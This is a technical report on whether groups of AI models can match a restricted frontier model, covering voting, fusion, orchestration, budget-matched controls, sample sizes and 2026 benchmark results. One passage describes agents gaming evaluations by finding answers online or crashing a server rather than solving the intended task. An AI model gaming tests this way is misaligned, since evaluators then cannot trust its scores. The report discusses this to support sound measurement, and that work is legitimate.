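In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) formed all 4,060 possible trios from 30 models and had each trio vote on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. A perfect router would have beaten the best member in every trio, but the vote did so in only 9.98%. This comparison slightly favors the best member because it is identified with hindsight. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.7% of trios.

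Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models scored 90.5%, while a vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing members for both accuracy and variety helps a little. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), five models selected this way had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate. A method that put more emphasis on avoiding overlap included GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked 11th for accuracy, and the group's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

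#### Averaging forecasts

Forecasting suits groups better than multiple choice, because a probability can be partly right. Suppose two events both happen. Model A gave them probabilities of 90% and 50%, and model B gave them 50% and 90%. Each model has an average squared error of 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70% for both events, with a squared error of only 0.09. For any number of forecasts $B$ of one event,

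$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-y)^2-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-\bar p)^2$$

where $p_b$ is one forecast, $\bar p$ is the average forecast, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree. The average forecast therefore always does at least as well as the members do on average, but it may still do worse than the best one.

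In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. They scored every combination of five forecasts from five models, with at most three from any one model. The best team used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third alone, yet leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were similar to each other.

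The limit of three forecasts per model ruled out single-model teams, so this search can't show that mixing models beats resampling one. A separate search could put all the weight on one model and still selected a mixture. Aitchison and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and scored the winning mixtures on the same questions they used to choose them, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

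### Repeated attempts need a way to recognise success

A vote usually needs most of the members to be right, but a search with a verifier needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.2$ and $k=10$, this is 89%. The formula applies to a single problem, so using a model's average score as $p$ can mislead. A model may score 20% because it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others. Ten attempts would then still solve only 20%, and adding a different model would help more than further attempts by the same one.

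The system also has to pick the right candidate out of the ten. Picking at random brings the success rate back to 20%. A vote can do worse, because if the model gives the same wrong answer in half of its attempts, more attempts make that answer more certain to win.

A verifier solves this problem to the extent that it rejects wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts the 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 71% of the time. With a limit of ten attempts, the system succeeds on about 69% of problems, compared with 89% if the verifier rejected every wrong answer. If the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers, an accepted answer is right only a third of the time, and more attempts can't raise the success rate above that.

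A formal proof comes closest to the ideal case. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so thousands of failed attempts waste only computing time. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Program tests are less reliable, since a faulty repair can pass all twenty tests of the billing program. An open-ended research question, such as how a new law will affect an industry, has no comparable check. A report's conclusion can be wrong even when every fact in it has a good source. If one panel member has written the best answer, the synthesiser must identify it by judgement alone.

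Using another model as the verifier brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers to mark the other models' work. These judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they shared. They also underrated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A group that uses its best member this way will reject the answers that could make the group more accurate than that member. A judge that reads the reasoning or runs a calculation may do better than one that only compares answers.

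### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A panel of six models makes at least six calls, so some of its gain over a single answer from one model may come from the extra attempts rather than from combining different models. A single-model control removes this advantage by giving one model the same number of calls, the same tools and the same budget as the group.

The case for mixing models goes back to 2024, when *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, arranged models in layers and gave each model all the answers from the previous layer. The mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. Those models are long out of date, and the benchmark measured how often a judge based on GPT-4 preferred an answer, not whether it was correct.

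In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a two-layer mixture of six models with the missing control, repeated samples from the best of the six. That model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 53.1 alone. Combining one answer from each of the six models with a synthesiser scored 59.1, while combining six answers from WizardLM with the same synthesiser scored 65.7. The mixture beat its best member's single answer, but resampling that member more than doubled the gain. The other five models scored between 25.4 and 43.9 alone, so adding variety meant including much weaker models.

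Mixing did better when the members were closer in strength. Li and colleagues tested mixtures of three small models, which specialised in general knowledge, programming and mathematics, on questions from all three fields. The two best mixtures beat combining six answers from the best all-round model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Using the right specialist for each field scored 62.7, against 60.0 for the best mixture. In another test, they combined 30 answers from one model, then added answers from a second. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was equally good, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was 5% weaker.

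OpenRouter later ran a similar control by fusing a model with itself. The synthesiser complicates such comparisons, because it may improve simply by copying a stronger model. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave one synthesiser different material to read on the same 200 questions:

| What the synthesiser read | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| No answers from other models | 46.5% | 46.5% |
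| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three separate answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The weaker panel made the synthesiser worse. The stronger panel raised its score by 15.5 points, but a single answer accounted for 8.8 of them. Three separate answers added 6.7 points over one answer and 3.3 over the same answer repeated. None of these comparisons includes the stronger panel's best member on its own, so the 62.0% doesn't show that the combination beat that model.

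#### Does discussion add anything?

Some systems let models read and answer each other before settling on a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of communicating systems. In 123 comparisons the group beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these it lost its lead when the single model could make several independent attempts. Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

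In one of the nine studies, averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote on the answers the agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The extra answers improved accuracy, but the discussion then reduced the gain.

Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the average doesn't describe multi-agent systems in general. Studies that hold computation constant also reach conflicting results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single models and groups the same number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning. The single models did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts. The paper explains that messages between models can lose information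 from the original material but can't add any. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) matched total computation instead and found that well-configured groups were more efficient, especially mixture-of-agents. It also found that using a larger model can be both better and cheaper than spending extra computation on smaller ones, which counts against building a substitute from much weaker members.

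### Tasks that divide into parts

Most of these experiments give every model the whole question. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead studied agents, models that work through a task in steps with tools, and let groups divide the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

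- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together;
- centralised groups, in which an orchestrator hands out and checks the work;
- decentralised groups, in which the agents discuss the task with each other;
- hybrids of the last two.

All of them had the same tools, instructions and maximum number of steps. For each benchmark, the table gives the average scores of the single agent and the best group design. Picking the best design after seeing the scores favours the groups somewhat.

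| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
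| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations, without waiting for each other. The orchestrator then combined their findings. Each PlanCraft task is a short sequence of steps in which each step depends on the last. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the third agent could have checked both itself. The group spent much of its allowance on messages. Independent agents did worst on PlanCraft, at 17.0%.

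Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, which suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense, because a good single agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination still takes effort. But the threshold is only a rough guide. On Workbench, the single agent was above it and the best group still gained, while on Terminal-Bench the single agent was well below it and the best group barely gained. The statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it, and the two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. An equal number of steps also did not mean equal cost, because groups processed 1.6 to 6.2 times as much text as a single agent.

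Even on suitable tasks, adding agents helps only up to a point. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rises and then falls as the number of agents grows, and that the peak depends on the task. In its system, the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents.

These results favour using a group when the work can be split into separate parts or checked reliably, and when the members are similarly strong but fail on different problems. The case for a group is weakest when every step depends on the one before, or when one model is much better than the rest and can make the extra attempts itself.

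### What the members lack

Routing and voting can't produce an answer that no member gives. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 tested models got wrong. A perfect router over those models would have missed all 160, though newer models may solve many of them.

Supporters of orchestration can respond that a task often has several steps. Suppose a task has two, and model A succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 30% of the time, while model B's rates are reversed. Alone, each completes 27% of tasks. If they work separately and their failures are independent, at least one completes 47%, which is the most a router could achieve by giving the whole task to one of them. If A does the first step and B the second, they complete 81%. A system that divides tasks can therefore exceed the routing ceiling, which limits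 systems that give each whole task to one model.

There is some evidence that a group can beat its best member in practice. On Terminal Bench 2.1, Fugu alternated between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 within tasks and scored 80.2, against 78.2 for GPT-5.5, its best member on that benchmark. The two-point margin is thin, and the GPT-5.5 score comes from a different source. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that groups of small models were about as accurate as much larger single agents. A group built from a model with 8 billion weights took 7.9 seconds per question, while a single model with 32 billion took 32.9. Each helper in the group got a short prompt for its own part, whereas the single agent processed the whole history at every turn.

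Models in a group can have different information as well as different skills. Suppose three models each hold a file containing either a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the sum of the three numbers is odd. Knowing only one or two of the numbers doesn't help, so a vote among models that each see one file is no better than a guess. If the models share their numbers, they can answer with certainty. A single model with all three files could do the same, so the group has an advantage only when no single model can have them all, perhaps because the files are too long or belong to different organisations.

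Even then, a group can fail if its models don't share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, a choice between four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of six other criteria, which favoured the right one, so the group had all the evidence between them. After a debate they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. In only 6% of cases, every copy mentioned both of its extra criteria. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Stronger models may communicate better than Llama 3.1 8B.

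When models divide a task, each part needs a member that can do it, but no member has to be able to do the whole task. If neither A nor B can do the second step at all, no plan will let them complete the task. A search tool may supply a missing fact, or an error message may lead a model to a method that neither would have tried, but the group then depends on outside help. It is also hard to show that a model can't do something. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time and look incapable. Yet 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one success, which a perfect verifier would identify.

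## What would count as matching a frontier model?

A group of models that beats its best member can still fall short of the frontier model that customers want to replace. People also use "match" to mean three different things: an equal score on one benchmark, equal performance across a broad range of tasks, or equal performance on the capabilities that led a government or developer to restrict the model.

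An equal score on one benchmark is the easiest kind of match to achieve. It supports a claim only about that kind of task, and barely supports even that if the benchmark is too easy to separate strong models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the three single models in Sakana AI's comparison scored between 92.0 and 94.3, so a score of 93 would be weak evidence of equality with any of them.

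A broad match requires more than an equal average. Suppose one system solves 90% of programming tasks and 50% of legal ones, while another solves 70% of both. Their averages are equal, but a software company that switched from the first to the second would notice the difference. When Thomas added Gemini 3.1 Pro to a panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the overall score went from 66.0 to 65.9, while the academic research score rose by 2.4 points and the general knowledge score fell by 2.7. With 100 tasks spread over ten domains, shifts this small may be due to chance, but an average would also hide real ones. Anyone claiming a broad match should therefore state the largest acceptable deficit in each domain.

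For Mythos 5, the restricted ability is mainly finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A group of models that equals Mythos 5 at writing research reports might still be far behind it at this. A group that equals it at exploiting vulnerabilities could defeat the purpose of the restriction, even if the group is behind at almost everything else and no ordinary customer would call it a replacement.

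Evaluators should choose among these meanings before they see any scores. Otherwise a company can run twenty benchmarks and then claim that the one with its most flattering result is the one that matters. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends defining in advance exactly which ability a test should measure and what it leaves out. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

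### Naming the model and the date

On 29 May 2026, Thomas reported "beyond-frontier performance", which at the time meant better than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic launched Fable 5 eleven days later, and the same scores no longer supported that description. A claim that names the comparison model and the date can still be checked after newer models launch.

"Frontier model" should also refer to something a person could use. Sakana AI's launch chart used the higher of Fable 5's and Mythos Preview's scores wherever both existed. That sets a demanding target, but there may be no single model that reaches it on every benchmark.

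Safeguards can change the target too. In OpenRouter's test, Fable 5's filters blocked 7 of the 100 tasks. A model that succeeded on 70% of the other 93 would score 70% if the evaluator left out the blocked tasks, but 65% if the evaluator counted them as failures. The Network advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. The filtered model is the right comparison for a customer replacing lost work, while the unfiltered model is the right one for a government worried about misuse.

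### Conditions for a fair comparison

Readers need a list of every component, including the orchestrator, judge, synthesiser and tools, or they may credit open-weight models with a closed synthesiser's work. The list should also name the company that hosts each open-weight model. The Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, for example because some store its weights less precisely or limit how much text it can read.

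#### Equal budgets

A fair test compares the group with two single models on the same budget. One is the frontier model, so that the group can't match it merely by making more attempts. The other is the best model left in the pool. If GPT-5.5 alone did as well as the group, customers would have a substitute for the withdrawn model, but combining models wouldn't have improved the results.

An equal number of calls can still hide unequal work. In a debate, $K$ agents answer over $T$ rounds, and from the second round onwards each agent also reads the other agents' latest answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate attempts by one model would process the same amount of text:

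$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

Here $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in a single attempt, and the question makes up the rest. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. If the answer is a fifth of the tokens in an attempt, the debate processes as much text as $15+40\times0.2=23$ separate attempts. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 attempts and scored 56.7% on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. A simple vote over 16 attempts scored 58.1% with fewer tokens.

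Budget settings are also an unreliable measure of work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that Gemini 2.5's visible reasoning in a single call levelled off well below the requested budget. Multi-agent systems produced more visible reasoning under the same setting because they make several calls. Evaluators should therefore compare what each system actually used, as far as providers disclose it.

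It is often impossible to match resources exactly, but an unequal comparison can still settle some questions. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a group shows a gain only if it beats a control that used at least as many resources. A gain is ruled out if a control did as well as the group while using no more resources. He applied the rule to 516 group configurations from the nine mostly sceptical studies he re-examined. The groups were ahead in 51 cases and not ahead in 356, and the other 109 could not be decided from the published figures.

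#### The same harness and the same grader

A test harness is the software that sets the tasks, runs the tools and collects the answers. If the group's harness has a better file editor than the frontier model's, the editor's contribution will look like the group's ability. The choice of grader matters as much as the harness. Thomas notes that on DRACO, the research benchmark he used, changing the model that grades the answers shifts scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems stay in the same order. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable.

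The Network recommends using the same graders throughout but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance, since wording that suits one model may handicap another. Evaluators must then tune the prompts on tasks that are not used for the final score. The Network suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and it counts using the same tasks for both among the most common and consequential mistakes. Training an orchestrator is tuning on a large scale, so its training tasks must also be kept out of the test.

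#### Answers on the web

Many benchmark questions and their answers are public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its own test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models solved the task by finding answers online in 0.3% of runs on the security benchmark Cybench, and by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified. On an internal security benchmark, 4.8% of runs succeeded because the model crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

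All these figures are lower bounds. The online rates are small, but a panel of six models that all search the web has more chances to find an answer than one model. The 4.8% is as large as many of the gaps between AI systems that evaluators try to measure. Evaluators can cut off the internet when a task doesn't need it. For research tasks, which do, they have to block pages that contain the questions or marking schemes and read the records of what each model fetched.

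Secret test questions are another protection. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, but it will first test models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

#### Repetition, cost and time

An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore recommends running every task several times; the Princeton researchers use five runs. Repeated runs also show differences between systems with the same average score. A system that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work with than one that fails a different 30% each time, because its owner can learn which tasks to send elsewhere. Someone other than the seller should also repeat the whole test, since a seller can choose the tasks, the settings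 and which run to publish.

Cost and time determine who could use the substitute. A group of models that matches a frontier model at fifty times the price would not be a practical replacement for most businesses, though a state might pay for it. Evaluators should report both the waiting time and the total running time across all models. If six models work in parallel for 30 seconds, the customer waits 30 seconds, but the total running time is three minutes.

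#### What official guidance covers

Government guidance on testing agents is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers both language models and agent systems. According to Princeton University, the draft calls for evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual tasks and qualify their claims. It treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

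The Network leaves agent evaluations to other documents but notes that many of its recommendations apply to them. Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment of any AI system, including agents. The Network's guide has no procedure for testing how a combined system performs after losing one of its models, so anyone evaluating a supposed substitute has to design that test.

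### Removing one provider at a time

The most direct test of dependence is to take providers away and measure the loss:

1. Run the full system and the named frontier model on the same tasks.
2. Remove every model from one provider, including any that serves as orchestrator, judge or synthesiser, and run the tasks again. Restore those models and do the same for the next provider.
3. Remove all the closed models together and run what is left, preferably from downloaded weights on the evaluator's own machines.
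4. Retrain the orchestrator for each smaller pool, using tasks from outside the test, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

If a removed model was the judge or synthesiser, another model has to take its place. The evaluator should decide how to choose the replacement before testing, because picking the one with the best test score would understate the performance lost by removing the original.

The runs without retraining estimate what customers would experience immediately after a withdrawal, while those with retraining estimate how much performance the operator could recover given time, data and money. The two results may differ little for an orchestrator like the Conductor, which Nielsen and colleagues trained on changing subsets of its workers. Sakana AI says customers can exclude particular models from Fugu's pool without retraining, and the runs without retraining would measure how much performance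 they lose by doing so.

*OrchSLM (2026)* reports a small version of step 2, in which researchers removed each of five small models in turn. Removing Qwen lowered the score by 11.2 points on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 4.9 on GPQA, but only 1.0 on GSM8K's easier mathematics problems. Removing any of the other four changed the score by at most one point on every benchmark. A pool of five models can thus rely heavily on one of them, though the extent varies by task.

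Removing providers one at a time can also make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose a group solves 80 of 100 tasks, and its open models can solve 50 of these on their own. Of the other 30, closed models A and B can both solve 24, only A can solve 3, and only B can solve 3. Assume that the orchestrator always finds a model that can solve the task. If either A or B is removed, the group still solves 77 tasks, so neither seems to matter much. If both are removed, it solves 50. An order covering both developers would have this effect, so step 3 can't be inferred from step 2.

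The score after each removal has to be compared with the frontier model's, because a group that began fifteen points ahead can lose ten and still match it.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose two systems each solve about 70% of tasks, and an evaluator wants to know whether one is better. A test at the 5% level reports a gap in only 5% of cases where none exists. A test with 80% power detects a real gap of the stated size four times out of five. If each system gets its own random sample of tasks, the number each needs is

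$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $d$ is the gap. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With $p=0.7$ and $d=0.05$, each system needs about 1,300 tasks. For a gap of two points it needs about 8,200, because halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks.

Running both systems on the same tasks reduces the number. With separate samples, one system may simply draw harder tasks. With shared tasks, a hard one is usually hard for both, and only the tasks that exactly one system solves affect the difference. If $u$ is the share of such tasks, then

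$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(u-d^2)}{d^2}$$

| Gap to detect | Separate samples, tasks per system | Same tasks, one system alone succeeds on 20% | Same tasks, one system alone succeeds on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,300 | 620 | 310 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 3,900 | 2,000 |

If the two systems' successes were unrelated, $u$ would be 42%, and running both systems on the same tasks would barely reduce the number of tasks needed. With 100 shared tasks and $u$ at 20%, the smallest gap a test would detect with 80% power is about 12 points. Running each task five times reduces the random variation in each task's result, but the sample still contains only 100 tasks.

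These formulas are for finding a difference, and failing to find one does not establish a match. On 20 tasks, almost any two strong systems will show no significant difference. To claim a match, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as five points, and show that the plausible range for the group's deficit stays within it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment on 250 shared questions, debate scored an estimated 1.5 points below a control with an equal token budget, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5 points. Because the interval extends below −5, 250 questions were too few to show that debate came within five points of the control.

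The removal test increases these demands because it requires several comparisons with the frontier model. With three closed providers, there are four reduced pools, each tested with and without retraining, for a total of eight comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. The evaluator can use a stricter threshold for every comparison, which requires more tasks, or announce beforehand that the claim will depend only on the pool without any closed models.

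## How did combined systems score against the restricted models in 2026?

In June 2026, combinations of models that were still on sale outscored Fable 5 on a test of research reports. On software repair, Sakana AI's strongest combination at the time scored well below Fable 5. Most of the figures come from companies that sell combined systems, and some of the leads shrink or disappear once the test conditions are taken into account.

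### Fusion on research reports

Thomas tested OpenRouter's Fusion on DRACO, a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity. Its 100 tasks require researched reports in ten fields. Each task has about 39 grading criteria, roughly half of them for factual accuracy and the rest for breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Some criteria have negative weights, so a report that gives dangerous medical advice loses points. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every report three times, and Thomas averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

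| Models that researched the question | Model that wrote the final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 69.0 (93 tasks) |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 68.3 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, run twice | Opus 4.8 | 65.5 |
| Fable 5 alone | Fable 5 | 65.3 (93 tasks) |
| GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 | 58.8 |
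| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.4 |

The pair of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat Fable 5 by 2.3 points, although neither model scored above 60.0 alone. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro widened the lead to 3.0 points. Both combinations use only closed models. The top-scoring panel includes Fable 5, so a customer who has lost access to Fable 5 can't use it.

#### Fusing a model with itself

Running Opus 4.8 twice and having it write a final answer from both reports is a single-model control for the pair, since both systems make the same number of calls. It splits the pair's gain over Opus alone into two parts:

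$$67.6-58.8=(65.5-58.8)+(67.6-65.5)=6.7+2.1$$

Of the 8.8 points, 6.7 came from running Opus twice and synthesising the results, and only 2.1 from replacing one of the two Opus runs with GPT-5.5. The two fused Opus runs matched Fable 5, so on this benchmark a customer could have replaced Fable 5 using a single model that Anthropic was still selling.

A second report raises the score so much partly because a research report earns credit for each criterion it meets, unlike a multiple-choice answer, which is either right or wrong. Suppose two reports each meet 24 of 39 equally weighted criteria, and 18 of these are the same. A synthesiser that keeps every correct point from both will meet 30, which raises the score from 62% to 77%. It may also copy their errors, which reduces the gain because the negative criteria deduct points for them.

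Part of the 6.7 points may come from extra tool calls. The test limited how many a model could make, and Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a larger limit. Two runs of Opus can make twice as many calls as one. A single run with double the limit would show how much the synthesis itself contributes, but Thomas doesn't report one.

A commenter quoted on Backlist attributes Fusion's result to the kind of task, saying that web research questions often contain traps and that an agent's answer depends on what it finds first. The commenter adds that the company FutureSearch saw the same effect with groups of agents on another research benchmark in mid-2025, and that the effect doesn't require fusion. This fits the control, because if a misleading page sends the first run in the wrong direction, a second run starts fresh whichever model performs it.

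#### Fable's missing tasks

Fable 5's filters blocked seven tasks, so its score covers the other 93, while the systems without Fable were scored on all 100. If the seven were unusually easy, the other systems gained an advantage by attempting them. For a system with an overall score of $S$ and an average of $x$ on those seven tasks, the score on the 93 that Fable completed is

$$\frac{100S-7x}{93}$$

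The Opus and GPT-5.5 pair would have to average about 98 on the seven missing tasks, far above its usual level, for its score on the rest to fall to Fable's 65.3. The three-model panel would have to average more than 100, which is impossible. The missing tasks therefore can't explain the panel's lead and almost certainly don't explain the pair's. Fable's tie with Opus fused with itself is less certain, because that system was behind Fable on the rest if it averaged more than about 68 on the seven.

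Opus 4.8 would have answered the blocked tasks for an ordinary Fable customer, but Thomas turned this fallback off to measure Fable itself. If Opus had scored its usual 58.8 on the blocked tasks, Fable with the fallback would have averaged about 64.8.

#### How precise the scores are

Thomas gives no margins of error. Suppose the gap between two systems varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. Over 100 tasks, the average gap has a standard error of

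$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{100}}=1.5$$

and a 95% interval extends about 2.9 points in each direction. On that assumption, the 6.7-point gain from self-fusion is clearly real, while the 2.1 points from adding GPT-5.5 and the 0.7 from adding Gemini could be chance. So could the pair's 2.3-point lead over Fable 5.

Changes in the set-up can move scores much further. On its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 40.6 in the May edition of Thomas's test and 60.3 in the June edition, about two weeks later. Kimi K2.6 rose from 27.3 to 53.7, while GPT-5.5 and both Gemini models moved by less than two points. Thomas called DeepSeek's June score surprising and suggested that the tool limit might be why Opus was not further ahead, but that would not explain DeepSeek's gain of almost 20 points. All the June systems had the same tools, so comparisons within June are safer than comparisons between the two editions.

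Thomas also discovered that models with web search were coming across DRACO's grading criteria while searching for other things. He blocked the sites known to host the criteria before producing the published results, but other sites may have copies.

Even if the scores are exactly right, they cover only one kind of work. Thomas says combining models probably helps with many other tasks too, but he had not tested any.

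### A competitor repeats the test

Three days after OpenRouter updated its post, TrustedRouter, a rival seller of model access, published *New SOTA* (2026). It reports that TrustedRouter's own panel of models scored 70.6 on the same 100 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro again graded the answers. The panel combined three closed models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash) with two open-weight models (Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer.

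TrustedRouter is another vendor that gains from a high score, as OpenRouter does, so its repetition of the test is not an independent audit. But it published its code, prompts, tool calls and graded answers, so outsiders can check its work. It graded each report once, while OpenRouter graded each one three times.

Each of the six single models scored within 3.6 points of OpenRouter's June figure, with GPT-5.5 at 63.0, Opus 4.8 at 60.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 59.9. The panel beat its best member by 7.6 points, the same margin by which OpenRouter's pair had beaten GPT-5.5. Both tests support the claim that a group can outscore its best member on DRACO.

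The claim to have beaten Fable 5 is weaker. Fable was offline by then, and TrustedRouter compared its panel with the score of 65.3 that OpenRouter had reported for Fable. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both scored two or three points higher in TrustedRouter's set-up than in OpenRouter's, so Fable might have too. A gain of that size would still leave Fable behind the panel. But a similar gain for OpenRouter's best combination would erase the 1.6-point lead that TrustedRouter claims over it.

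TrustedRouter credits the open-weight models with adding useful disagreement, but it ran no control in which Opus answered five times. It did test GPT-5.5 in place of Opus as the synthesiser. Working from the same five reports and the same judge's analysis, GPT-5.5 wrote final answers that scored 62.2, compared with 70.6 for Opus. The 62.2 is slightly below what GPT-5.5 scored on its own and about three points below Fable 5.

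The panel's advantage over a single model disappeared when GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.8 as synthesiser, even though four other models were available, including the two open-weight ones. If the June directive had also covered Opus 4.8, the system would have lost both a panel member and the only synthesiser known to give the panel that advantage. Another model might have worked well as synthesiser, but TrustedRouter reports results for only these two with the full panel.

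OpenRouter's table also appears in vLLM's description of its own version of Fusion. vLLM states that the numbers are OpenRouter's and not a benchmark of vLLM's software, so they aren't a second measurement.

### Fugu-Ultra against its own workers

Sakana AI tested its orchestrators on eleven benchmarks, mostly in programming, science and handling long documents. Fugu-Ultra 1.0, released in June, had three closed models in its pool, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares it with the best of the three on each benchmark, using scores from Sakana AI's technical report.

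| Benchmark | Kind of task | Fugu-Ultra | Best worker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder programming problems | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | +2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 |
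| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about scientific charts | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | +2.4 |
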